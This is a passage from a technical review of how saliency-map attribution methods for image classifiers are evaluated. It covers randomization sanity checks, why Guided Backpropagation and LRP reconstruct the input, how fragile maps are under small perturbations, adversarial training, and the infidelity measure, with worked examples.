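Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, which discards its overall size. The size matters for Integrated Gradients, because completeness gives the sum of its scores a meaning. In *A Note about* (2018), a reply to the workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly printed that sum below each map as they randomized the network. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge the property but argue that people cannot see it in a picture. That is a fair defense of a test of what viewers learn from a map, but a weaker one for a test of what the attribution contains.

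### Which methods passed

The gradient map passed both tests. It changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, and it changed substantially under the label test, as did its SmoothGrad version.

They also count Grad-CAM as sensitive to the weights, and its highlighted regions became more disconnected under the label test. But on Inception v3, the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps stayed near the top of the range, as it did for the methods that failed. SSIM compares local patterns, so it may score Grad-CAM's maps as similar because they are coarse and smooth. Even so, Grad-CAM passes less clearly than the gradient does.

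Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized, and their curves on this measure coincided with the gradient's. The correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG all stayed much higher. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks were randomized. Training on shuffled labels also scrambled the signs but left the outline, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the resulting maps for legitimate ones. Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on whether the user needs the signs, but in either case the visible outline is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

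Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. (Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail.) An earlier version of the paper wrongly reported that neither method's maps changed at all, however much of the network was random. A reviewer had asked whether the implementation was correct, since the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation maps. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug had kept both methods' maps from changing when the early layers were randomized.

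Adebayo and colleagues corrected the claim in an erratum. Guided Backpropagation is unaffected by the weights of the higher layers, but its maps become distorted once the lower layers are random. Even then, the map from a completely random network closely resembles the input image. The corrected result is narrower but still damaging, because the higher layers turn the detected features into a class decision. The bug probably also affected a figure in the earlier version, in which a trained and a random network gave nearly indistinguishable maps of a child's X-ray.

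The independent version of the weight test gave similar results to the cascade. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps remained almost unchanged whichever layer was randomized, although the bug may have exaggerated this result for the early layers. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input preserved the structure of the image.

The workshop paper had made the broader claim that trained and random networks give similar explanations in general. It used only rank correlation to measure similarity, on 200 images per dataset. The main study added other measures and the label test, and its conclusions differ by method.

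Researchers still use the cascade. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images from four apple classes. The table shows the average rank correlation between the original map and the map after randomization. Each row keeps the randomization from the row above and adds more.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
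| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The failure seems specific to the layers that make the final decision. Randomizing them hardly changed SmoothGrad's maps, but randomizing the next blocks changed the maps a great deal, so most of the map does depend on learned weights. The test used only 40 images and one network, so the result may not carry over to other classifiers.

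### Multiplying by the input prints the image onto the map

The outline survives in Integrated Gradients and gradient times input because both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline scores zero whatever the network does, and one far from the baseline tends to get a large score even when the derivative is random.

Adebayo and colleagues checked this without a network. They multiplied the same ImageNet images by two different random vectors and compared the products. The products remained similar even when the vectors differed greatly, because the image dominated both.

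The linear model makes the point exactly. For f(x) = w·x, the derivative is w everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ

The paper mistakenly prints an extra factor of ½ here, which would halve the sum of the scores and so violate completeness. This doesn't affect the argument, because rescaling the map removes any constant factor. With random weights, the gradient map is white noise and the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

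A reviewer traced the problem to the baseline. Multiplying by the input makes zero, which is black, the baseline. That makes some sense for handwritten digits, where black means there is no stroke, but in a photograph a black object is as real as a white one. On this view, the visible outline is a side effect of an arbitrary baseline, and that arbitrariness is the better reason to avoid these methods on photographs. This also explains why the effect is strongest on digits, where most of the image is exactly zero.

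### Edges without any training

Multiplication cannot explain why gradient-like maps of untrained networks also show outlines. Adebayo and colleagues studied the simplest convolutional network they could, with one 3-by-3 filter w, a ReLU at each position, and an output l(x) that adds up all the responses. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border, the derivative for pixel (i, j) is

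∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

The filter is the same everywhere, so the derivative depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region, all nine are in the same state and every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge, some units can be active and others inactive, so the scores there differ from those in the surrounding area.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let each unit compute the value of its pixel plus the pixel on its right minus the pixel on its left, and let the row drop from brightness 5 to brightness 1:

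- Pixels: 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1
- Units active: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1
- Gradient: 1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1

The row continues in both directions, so the ends need no special treatment. The only inactive unit is the one just past the drop, where 1 + 1 − 5 is negative. The gradient is 1 everywhere except near the edge, even though one flat region is five times as bright as the other. Nobody trained this filter to find edges, and most other filters that respond to a drop in brightness would mark the same place with different numbers.

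Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may hold for deeper networks, but they do not prove it. One reviewer found the analysis "rather hand wavy" and noted that the example maps did not strictly imitate an edge detector. Another argued that a one-layer convolutional network does detect edges, so a map that shows them may be correct. The second reviewer is right that such a map can be correct, since the gradient above is an accurate local attribution for this network. But the gradient also looks like a meaningful drawing of an object, and viewers easily conclude from it that the network recognized the object.

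To compare saliency maps with edge detectors, Adebayo and colleagues made Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps of a photograph, then blacked out everything except its edges and made the maps again. The two sets looked alike. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because a detected edge often coincides with a part of the object that a viewer expects to matter. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the maps don't reflect the model, since a trained network also uses edges. The evidence is stronger when the same maps also change little after randomization.

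### How Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the image

Guided Backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so there must be another reason its maps resemble the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the resemblance for a network with one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by a layer of random class weights.

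If an image patch is treated as a vector y, the map at that patch is a sum of filters, each multiplied by the signal that comes back from the class score. The ordinary ReLU rule removes every filter that responded negatively to the patch, so the remaining filters all have a positive component along y. Guided Backpropagation also removes every negative signal, so these filters enter the sum with positive weights. Their components perpendicular to y cancel because equally many filters lean each way, so the sum points along y and the map reproduces the patch.

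In symbols, if V is the random class weight attached to a filter w, the average contribution to the map is

E[h(V)] × E[w · 1(w·y > 0)]

where 1(w·y > 0) equals 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. The second factor points in the direction of y. For the ordinary gradient, h(V) = V, which averages zero, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. For Guided Backpropagation, h(V) is the larger of V and 0, which has a positive average. Nie and colleagues conclude that with enough filters the map approximates the input image for every class. For filters that cover 3 by 3 color pixels, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

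Small filters matter because reconstructing a short vector takes fewer random filters than reconstructing a long one. In one experiment, Guided Backpropagation produced a worse picture from a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each taking the whole image as input, than from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Trained networks are harder to analyze because their filters are no longer random and they ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result as a partial reconstruction, in which training determines which patches appear. Their argument that the class makes almost no difference is much less rigorous than the result for random networks, because it relies on an approximation that they support with the weights of two arbitrarily chosen units.

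The experiments support it, however. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16, another large network trained on ImageNet, and made maps for two random classes for each of 10,000 images. The two gradient maps differed far more than the two Guided Backpropagation maps. When they loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the later layers random, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. This agrees with the erratum by Adebayo and colleagues.

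In a further experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation would have scored better on a test of stability alone, even though its map did not reflect the change in the network's classification.

### How the class gets lost on the way down

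Guided Backpropagation belongs to a group of methods that replace the gradient with a modified signal. Another prominent method in this group is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, according to how much each contributed. A popular version passes back only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues showed why this version loses information about the class.

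Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the signal by a matrix, and if the method keeps only positive contributions, no matrix has a negative entry. Suppose every layer has two units and sends ⅔ of each unit's relevance to the unit directly below and ⅓ to the other. The signal for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the signal for "dog" as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two classes get almost the same map.

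Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix under fairly general conditions. A rank-1 matrix has the form cγᵀ and turns any vector v into (γᵀv)c, a multiple of c. The upper layers can then change only the size and sign of the map, and rescaling the map removes differences in size. Negative entries prevent this by preserving differences between the signals.

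Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most of the modified methods, the map for the correct class and the map for a random class had an SSIM close to 1. For gradient-based and other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. In a picture with both a Persian cat and a spaniel, the LRP maps for the two animals were nearly identical. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that did not have this problem. It passes back differences from a baseline and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers separated the positive and negative contributions, DeepLIFT had the same problem as the other modified methods.

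Such maps can still be useful for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence. The maps become problematic when a user wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

The rank-1 argument does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) shows that Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP both drop terms in a way that brings the signal closer to the input. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, the resulting signal approximates the image, and the theorem of Nie and colleagues is a special case of this result. Zheng and colleagues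 propose reading the maps as the input information that the network uses, rather than as importance scores. This keeps some use for the maps but gives up the claim that a bright pixel mattered to a particular class score.

New variants still show this insensitivity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested its own method, SplitLRP, by randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. Spearman correlation and HOG similarity remained at about 1.00 and 0.99, but SSIM fell to roughly 0.5. The paper presents the test as a complementary diagnostic because others have criticized top-down randomization.

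### Ruling methods out

Adebayo and colleagues claim only that a method that fails their tests, by not responding to the model or the labels, is inadequate for debugging a network, finding outliers in the data, or explaining the relationship the network learned between images and classes. They describe the study as a step toward more rigorous evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods. One reviewer wanted a list of recommended methods, but the tests cannot provide one. A method that fails when the network is trained on one task may also pass on another, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on what the network was trained to do.

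Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the resulting noise as a map. The map would change completely with any change to the weights but would explain nothing.

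## The objection that saliency maps change under tiny perturbations

A saliency map can pass the randomization tests and still change for no reason a user can see. Two research groups found that barely noticeable changes to an image changed the maps while the network's answer stayed the same. A third group changed the numbers that encode an image, adjusted the network to compensate, and found that some maps changed even though every output was identical.

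### Same label, different map

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second image looks identical and the network also labels it malignant, but its map highlights a different spot, the doctor has no way to choose between the two spots. Someone could also alter the image on purpose, and the doctor would have no warning because the diagnosis would stay the same.

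Ghorbani and colleagues tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network had classified correctly. They altered the photographs, changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 at the strongest setting. Some alterations were random, with every value going up or down by the full amount. They found the others by searching for small changes that would disturb the map without changing the network's label. One search lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's center of mass as far as possible.

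After random alterations, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever method made the map. Alterations found by search changed the rankings much more, although Integrated Gradients rankings changed less than those of the other two methods. In one photograph of a trailer truck, an alteration found this way moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

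The 30 percent figure makes the maps seem more different than they look. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2 percent of such an image, so two maps can highlight the same object and share few of those pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random alterations did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. They also found that shifts in the center of mass matched people's impression of a changed map better than pixel overlap did. The searches that moved the center of mass are therefore better evidence that a user would be misled.

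### Steering a map toward a chosen picture

A small perturbation can leave the predicted label unchanged but shift the scores of other classes, which might justify a change in the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, ruled this out by searching for small perturbations that kept all the class probabilities nearly constant. They also chose in advance what the new map should look like.

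For each of six methods, researchers took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph until its map resembled the map of the other. For instance, a picture of a dog was given the map of a cat. In another example, the map contained a readable sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The network, VGG-16, still gave every altered image its original label, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001. Gradient maps were just as easy to manipulate on three other networks.

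The six methods included Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP. The Guided Backpropagation map had hardly changed in the panda experiment by Nie and colleagues, but they were trying to change the label. The map turned out to be easy to change once someone tried to.

These searches need access to the network's weights, so they show what an informed attacker could do, not how often maps go wrong by accident. The random alterations in the earlier study are better evidence about accidents, and they had milder effects.

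### A shift that the first layer cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, altered the input and the network together. Each unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose we add the same vector m to every image and replace b with b − w·m. The unit then computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

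Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The first layer gives the same responses in both networks, so every later layer does too. Both networks classified 98.3 percent of the digits correctly.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and a form of LRP gave different maps. Adding SmoothGrad to a method did not change whether its maps differed, because averaging the maps of noisy copies of the input preserves the underlying method's dependence on the shift.

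A linear model shows why. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 4), the output is 7 and gradient times input gives (3, 4). Subtracting 1 from both inputs gives (0, 3), and the function, adjusted to compensate, becomes 3x₁ + x₂ + 4, which still outputs 7. But gradient times input now gives (0, 3), which assigns the first feature no importance.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem when the baseline stays at zero, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps explain the same score relative to different images. Kindermans and colleagues found that the maps agreed again when they used the darkest value in each dataset as the baseline. This fix failed when they shifted the inputs by adding a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with either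 baseline.

A baseline with the same cat added would have fixed Integrated Gradients, because the method uses only the difference between image and baseline and the gradients along the line between them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these maps depend on the encoding and the baseline, but weaker evidence of fragility in the ordinary sense, since the shift between encodings changes every pixel by the full range from black to white. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalizing the data to undo the shift would have restored many of the maps. They object that this solution is case-by-case, and a user who doesn't know about a shift cannot correct for it.

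### Measuring the largest change

To compare methods, researchers need a number for how far a map can move. Yeh and colleagues define the max-sensitivity of an attribution method Φ, for a model f and an image x, as

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The measure is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than r. In their main experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 0.1. They rescaled every attribution to length 1, so the measure ranged from 0 for an unchanged map to 2 for a map in which every score had reversed its sign.

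An older measure, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of the change in the attribution to the distance the input has moved. It works badly for gradient maps of ReLU networks, because their gradients jump. For the earlier function, the larger of 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂, the gradient changes from (3, 1) at (2.01, 2) to (1, 3) at (2, 2.01). This is a change of length 2.83 over a distance of about 0.014, so the ratio is 200. With the two points ten times closer, the ratio is 2,000, and it grows without limit as they approach each other. Max-sensitivity remains 2.83 because it does not divide by the distance.

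Max-sensitivity is also easy to estimate by sampling. Yeh and colleagues tried 50 random points around each image and kept the largest change. The true maximum cannot be smaller than this estimate but may be much larger, since random sampling is unlikely to hit the alterations a deliberate search would find. A low estimate is therefore good evidence of stability under random noise but not under attack.

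### Why curvature permits fragility

The gradient map changes quickly where the model curves sharply. The Hessian H is the matrix of a function's second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. If the input moves from x to x + δ, adding up the changes along the way gives

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt

Suppose the norm of the Hessian, meaning the most it can stretch any vector, is at most L everywhere within distance r of x. Then the integrand is never longer than L‖δ‖, and neither is the integral. Since ‖δ‖ is at most r,

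‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ Lr

The gradient map therefore changes by at most L times r. For a linear model, L is zero, so the map doesn't change. For f(x) = 5x², the second derivative is 10 everywhere, so a step of 0.1 changes the gradient by exactly 1. This equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general. The change can be smaller for other models, because a model can curve sharply in one direction while a step in another direction leaves the gradient unchanged.

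In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear piece, and the gradient jumps at the borders between pieces. The gradient therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant L on a region that contains such a jump. Researchers usually analyze a close, smooth approximation of the network instead, which has very high curvature near those borders.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain how a saliency map can change while the output stays constant, which this derivation does not. The inputs with a given output form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns at a sharp bend. Walking one meter along a circular contour turns the uphill direction by about half a degree if the radius is 100 meters, and by 57 degrees if it is one meter. For networks with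 rounded corners, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance traveled along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that are very close together can have very different saliency maps.

The number of inputs matters as well. Ghorbani and colleagues analyze the simple model g(w·x), in which g is a curved function of a weighted sum. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w. When the input changes by δ, every score changes by the proportion

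(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Suppose w has length 1 and its d weights are equal, so each is 1/√d. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, w·δ is ε√d. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the size of w·δ is typically about ε. For an image of 150,000 numbers, the coordinated change is nearly 400 times as effective, which helps explain why the searches did so much more damage than noise.

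However, the model does not show how the pattern in a map changes. All its scores grow or shrink by the same proportion, so the map looks identical after rescaling, and Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled their maps. The pattern can change only in a network with many units whose contributions change by different proportions. The experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues fit the claim about dimension, since maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were less fragile than maps for ImageNet photographs, but the two experiments also used different networks.

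### Whether the map or the model is at fault

If curvature causes the instability, the map may be correct and the model's gradient may change sharply between nearby inputs, as with the function whose gradient swaps. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point to warn against misreading their results. They conclude that the network is fragile and the method works correctly, because each map accurately shows how the network responds around its own image. On this view, the remedy is to build a smoother model.

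The reply is correct for gradient maps, both in the ImageNet experiments and in those of Dombrowski and colleagues. It is also plausible for Integrated Gradients. The method's attributions for the altered image still satisfy completeness, so the new map can accurately describe how the model's score built up.

The reply does not cover Guided Backpropagation or the positive-only version of LRP. Anyone defending these methods would have to show that their maps track the model's response, which is difficult given the evidence that they lose information about the class.

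The reply also doesn't cover the constant shift. The two networks in that experiment have the same gradients at corresponding images, so neither is more jagged than the other. The linear example has no curvature, yet gradient times input still changed from (3, 4) to (0, 3). Retraining can't fix this, so a user has to choose a baseline that moves with the data or use a method that doesn't multiply by the input.

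Even where the reply holds and the map is accurate, it may not tell users what they want to know. The doctor choosing a biopsy site wants to know which tissue led to the diagnosis, and may not care how the score would respond to an invisible change in brightness. Other methods can be stable on a function whose gradient changes abruptly. The function with the swapping gradient has the value 8.03 at (2.01, 2). Setting the first input to zero lowers it to 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it to 6.03, so the occlusion map is (2.03, 2.00). At (2, 2.01), the occlusion map is (2.00, 2.03). Between the same two points, the gradient map changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3).

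Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analyze this difference for occlusion, SHAP, LIME and RISE, which all compare the model's outputs with and without some of the features. The stability of these maps depends on how steep the model's function is, not on how sharply it curves. An occlusion score, for example, is the difference between two outputs. If the output changes by at most K per unit of distance, moving the image by r changes each output by at most Kr and the score by at most 2Kr, even if the function has a corner.

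The guarantee is weak when K is large. It also assumes that the method fills in hidden pixels with fixed values or with values drawn independently of the visible pixels. If the fill depends on the visible pixels, Lin and colleagues need an extra term to account for how it changes with them. In their experiments, models with smaller K had more stable maps. The case for changing the model therefore also applies to methods that don't use gradients, though for these the model has to be less steep.

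### Training a smoother model

The usual way to make a model smoother is adversarial training, which was designed to stabilize the model's predicted label rather than its saliency map. At each step, the training program searches for a small alteration of the image that maximizes the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

Yeh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect steadier maps. For a two-class classifier and perturbations of size at most ε, they prove that the average error under attack is no larger than the ordinary error, plus ε times the average size of the gradient, plus ε²/2 times the average of the largest nearby Hessian norm. They infer that adversarial training in effect penalizes large gradients and high curvature. The inequality suggests this but does not prove it, because it shows that a smooth, accurate model has a low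 error under attack, not that a model with a low error under attack is smooth.

Their experiment on MNIST supports the inference. The max-sensitivity of gradient maps was 2.32 for an ordinary network and 0.21 for an adversarially trained one. Infidelity, the mean squared difference between the output changes an attribution predicts and the actual changes, fell from 2.42 to 0.36. It makes sense that both improved, because the gradient perfectly describes a model without curvature, and the Hessian bound that limits how much the map can change also limits its infidelity.

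The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The value of 2.32 is above 2, the maximum for maps rescaled to length 1, so these figures must use a different scale from the paper's main results. If the maps kept their original size, a network with smaller gradients would score better even if the pattern in its maps were no steadier. Infidelity has a similar weakness, since halving all of a model's outputs divides it by four. Infidelity fell by a factor of five to nine for every attribution method compared, including those that do not use gradients. The robust network may have been easier to explain, or its output may have changed less when Yeh and colleagues perturbed the image.

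In March 2026, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) also reported the drawbacks of such training. The study trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. It used ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The block applies a small Gaussian blur to each channel after the first stage of the network, mixes the channels, and adds the result to the original feature maps. It is meant to suppress abrupt variations that would otherwise reach the gradient.

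The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and a faithfulness score based on ROAD, the deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbors. A higher score means the output fell faster as the highest-ranked pixels were removed.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Gradient, faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
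| Integrated Gradients, faithfulness | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Gradient, faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, faithfulness | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Gradient, faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients, faithfulness | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two smaller datasets and by 25 on ImageNette, where blurring lowered it by another 4. The ImageNette network still gained little protection, and it classified only about 12 percent of images correctly under attack.

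Faithfulness mostly held steady or rose, but blurring reduced it for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST and, slightly, on ImageNette. The scores also come from different networks. If adversarial training leads a network to rely on fewer pixels, its output may fall faster during deletion even if the map is no more accurate. The scores are reasonable evidence that making the maps more stable did not make them less faithful, and weaker evidence that it made them more faithful.

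The study's two measures of stability gave conflicting results. When the researchers added random noise that left the label unchanged, adversarially trained networks had steadier maps than ordinary ones, and blurring made them steadier still. But relative output stability, which divides the proportional change in the map by the change in the class scores, got worse. Lower values are better, and for gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST this value rose from 11.0 to 13.1 with adversarial training, then fell to 11.8 with blurring. Ordinary training had the best value for gradient maps on all three datasets.

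Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training that blurring partly repairs, but it may be a result of how they measure stability. Suppose an ordinary network's map changes by 10 percent while its class scores move by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. If a robust network's map changes by 5 percent while its class scores move by 0.1, the ratio is 0.5. The robust network gets a worse value even though its map is steadier, because its class scores are steadier too. Adversarial training also made the maps sparser, and many scores in a sparse map are close to zero, where even a tiny change is large in proportion.

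Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated their trust in the model's classification on a five-point scale, averaging 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. They trusted the robust networks more, even though those networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The ratings measure how plausible the maps looked, and relying on the maps could have led the students to choose the worse classifier.

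Neither study repeated the searches that established the objection. Yeh and colleagues sampled random points, and Bhusal and colleagues' clearest gains were against random noise, so their results do not show how well a retrained network's maps would withstand deliberate attempts to change them. Retraining also produces a different network, so it does not help a hospital explain decisions its classifier has already made. The hospital can only make that classifier's maps steadier by changing how it computes them, for example by averaging over nearby inputs.

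## A faithfulness measure fitted to the context

A hospital that changes how it computes its classifier's maps needs to know whether the new maps still describe the classifier. Stability alone can't show that they do. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which tests how well an attribution predicts the drops in the class score when the evaluator perturbs the image. The evaluator chooses the kind of perturbation, so the test can match what the map's users want to know.

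### Predicted and actual drops

For a model f, an image x and an attribution Φ, the infidelity is

INFD(Φ) = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

- I is the perturbation, a random vector that the evaluator subtracts from the image. Where an entry of I is zero, the image stays as it was.
- I·Φ multiplies each entry of I by the matching importance score and adds up the products. This is the drop in the class score that the attribution predicts.
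- f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop, which the evaluator finds by running the network on the altered image.
- E averages the squared difference over the distribution of perturbations.

Infidelity is zero when the attribution predicts every drop exactly. The gradient of a linear model achieves this for any choice of I. For example, if f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the actual drop and the drop predicted by the gradient (3, 1) are both 3I₁ + I₂.

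A deletion curve depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, but infidelity also depends on the size of the map's scores. At the input (1, 4), x₁ contributes 3 points to this linear model's score and x₂ contributes 4. A map that gave x₂ 400 points instead of 4 would have the same deletion curve as the correct map but a very large infidelity.

Infidelity grew out of an earlier measure by Ancona and colleagues, who set groups of features to zero and correlated the resulting drops in the model's output with the sums of those features' scores. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness as this correlation over random groups of a fixed size. The correlation stays the same if all the scores double or if they all rise by the same amount. It is undefined when every removal causes the same drop. Yeh and colleagues chose the squared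 error partly because it is easier to minimize, which lets them calculate the best attribution for any choice of I.

### Choosing the perturbation

The distribution of I determines what infidelity measures. The table lists the main options, most of them from Yeh and colleagues, where x₀ is the baseline.

| Perturbation | Altered input | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, I = x − x₀ | The baseline itself | Do the scores add up to the whole change from the baseline? |
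| Noisy baseline, I = x − (x₀ + noise) | A random input near the baseline | Do they still roughly add up when the baseline is uncertain? |
| Several baselines | One of several reference images | Do they add up for each reference? |
| Feature subsets | The image with some features at the baseline | Do the scores of a group of features match what the group contributes? |
| Square patches | The image with one square blacked out | Do the scores in a region match the effect of hiding it? |
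| A tiny change to one feature | An almost identical image | Do the scores match the slope of the model at this image? |

Yeh and colleagues designed the square patches for photographs. They argue that removing scattered pixels means little because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what is missing, and that an image has far too many subsets of pixels to cover. In their experiments, the squares were up to 10 pixels wide on MNIST digits, up to 15 on CIFAR-10 images and between 10 and 30 on ImageNet photographs.

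Overlapping squares can still separate the contributions of individual pixels. Suppose that, in a row of three pixels, blacking out the middle one lowers the model's score by 3, blacking out the left pair lowers it by 5, and the right pair by 4. Only pixel scores of 2, 3 and 1, from left to right, add up to all three drops, although the evaluator never hid either end pixel alone.

### A model that multiplies its inputs

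The function f(x) = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). With a baseline of zero, the output falls to 0 if the evaluator removes either feature or both.

The gradient at this point is (3, 2). Integrated Gradients normally gives (3, 3), but those scores are already multiplied by the input. The term I·Φ would multiply by the input again, so the formula needs the local attribution instead. This is the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, which is (1.5, 1). The table shows the drop that each attribution predicts. The last column is the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity when the three removals are equally likely.

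| Feature removed | Actual drop | Gradient (3, 2) | Integrated Gradients (1.5, 1) | Optimum (2, 4/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| x₂ | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Infidelity | | 12 | 6 | 4 |

The gradient has no error when one feature is removed, but it predicts twice the actual drop when both are removed, a squared error of 36. Integrated Gradients has a squared error of 9 for each single removal and none for the double removal. The average squared error over the three removals is 36/3 = 12 for the gradient and 18/3 = 6 for Integrated Gradients.

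Integrated Gradients has lower infidelity here only because the evaluator removes both features together often enough. If the evaluator removes both features with probability q and a single feature otherwise, the gradient's infidelity is 36q and that of Integrated Gradients is 9(1 − q). The gradient therefore has lower infidelity whenever q is below one fifth.

Even the optimum has an infidelity of 4, because no pair of scores can predict all three drops. Each feature would have to contribute 6, but the two together would also have to contribute 6. A positive infidelity therefore doesn't prove that a method's scores are wrong, since the model may depend on combinations of features that separate scores cannot express.

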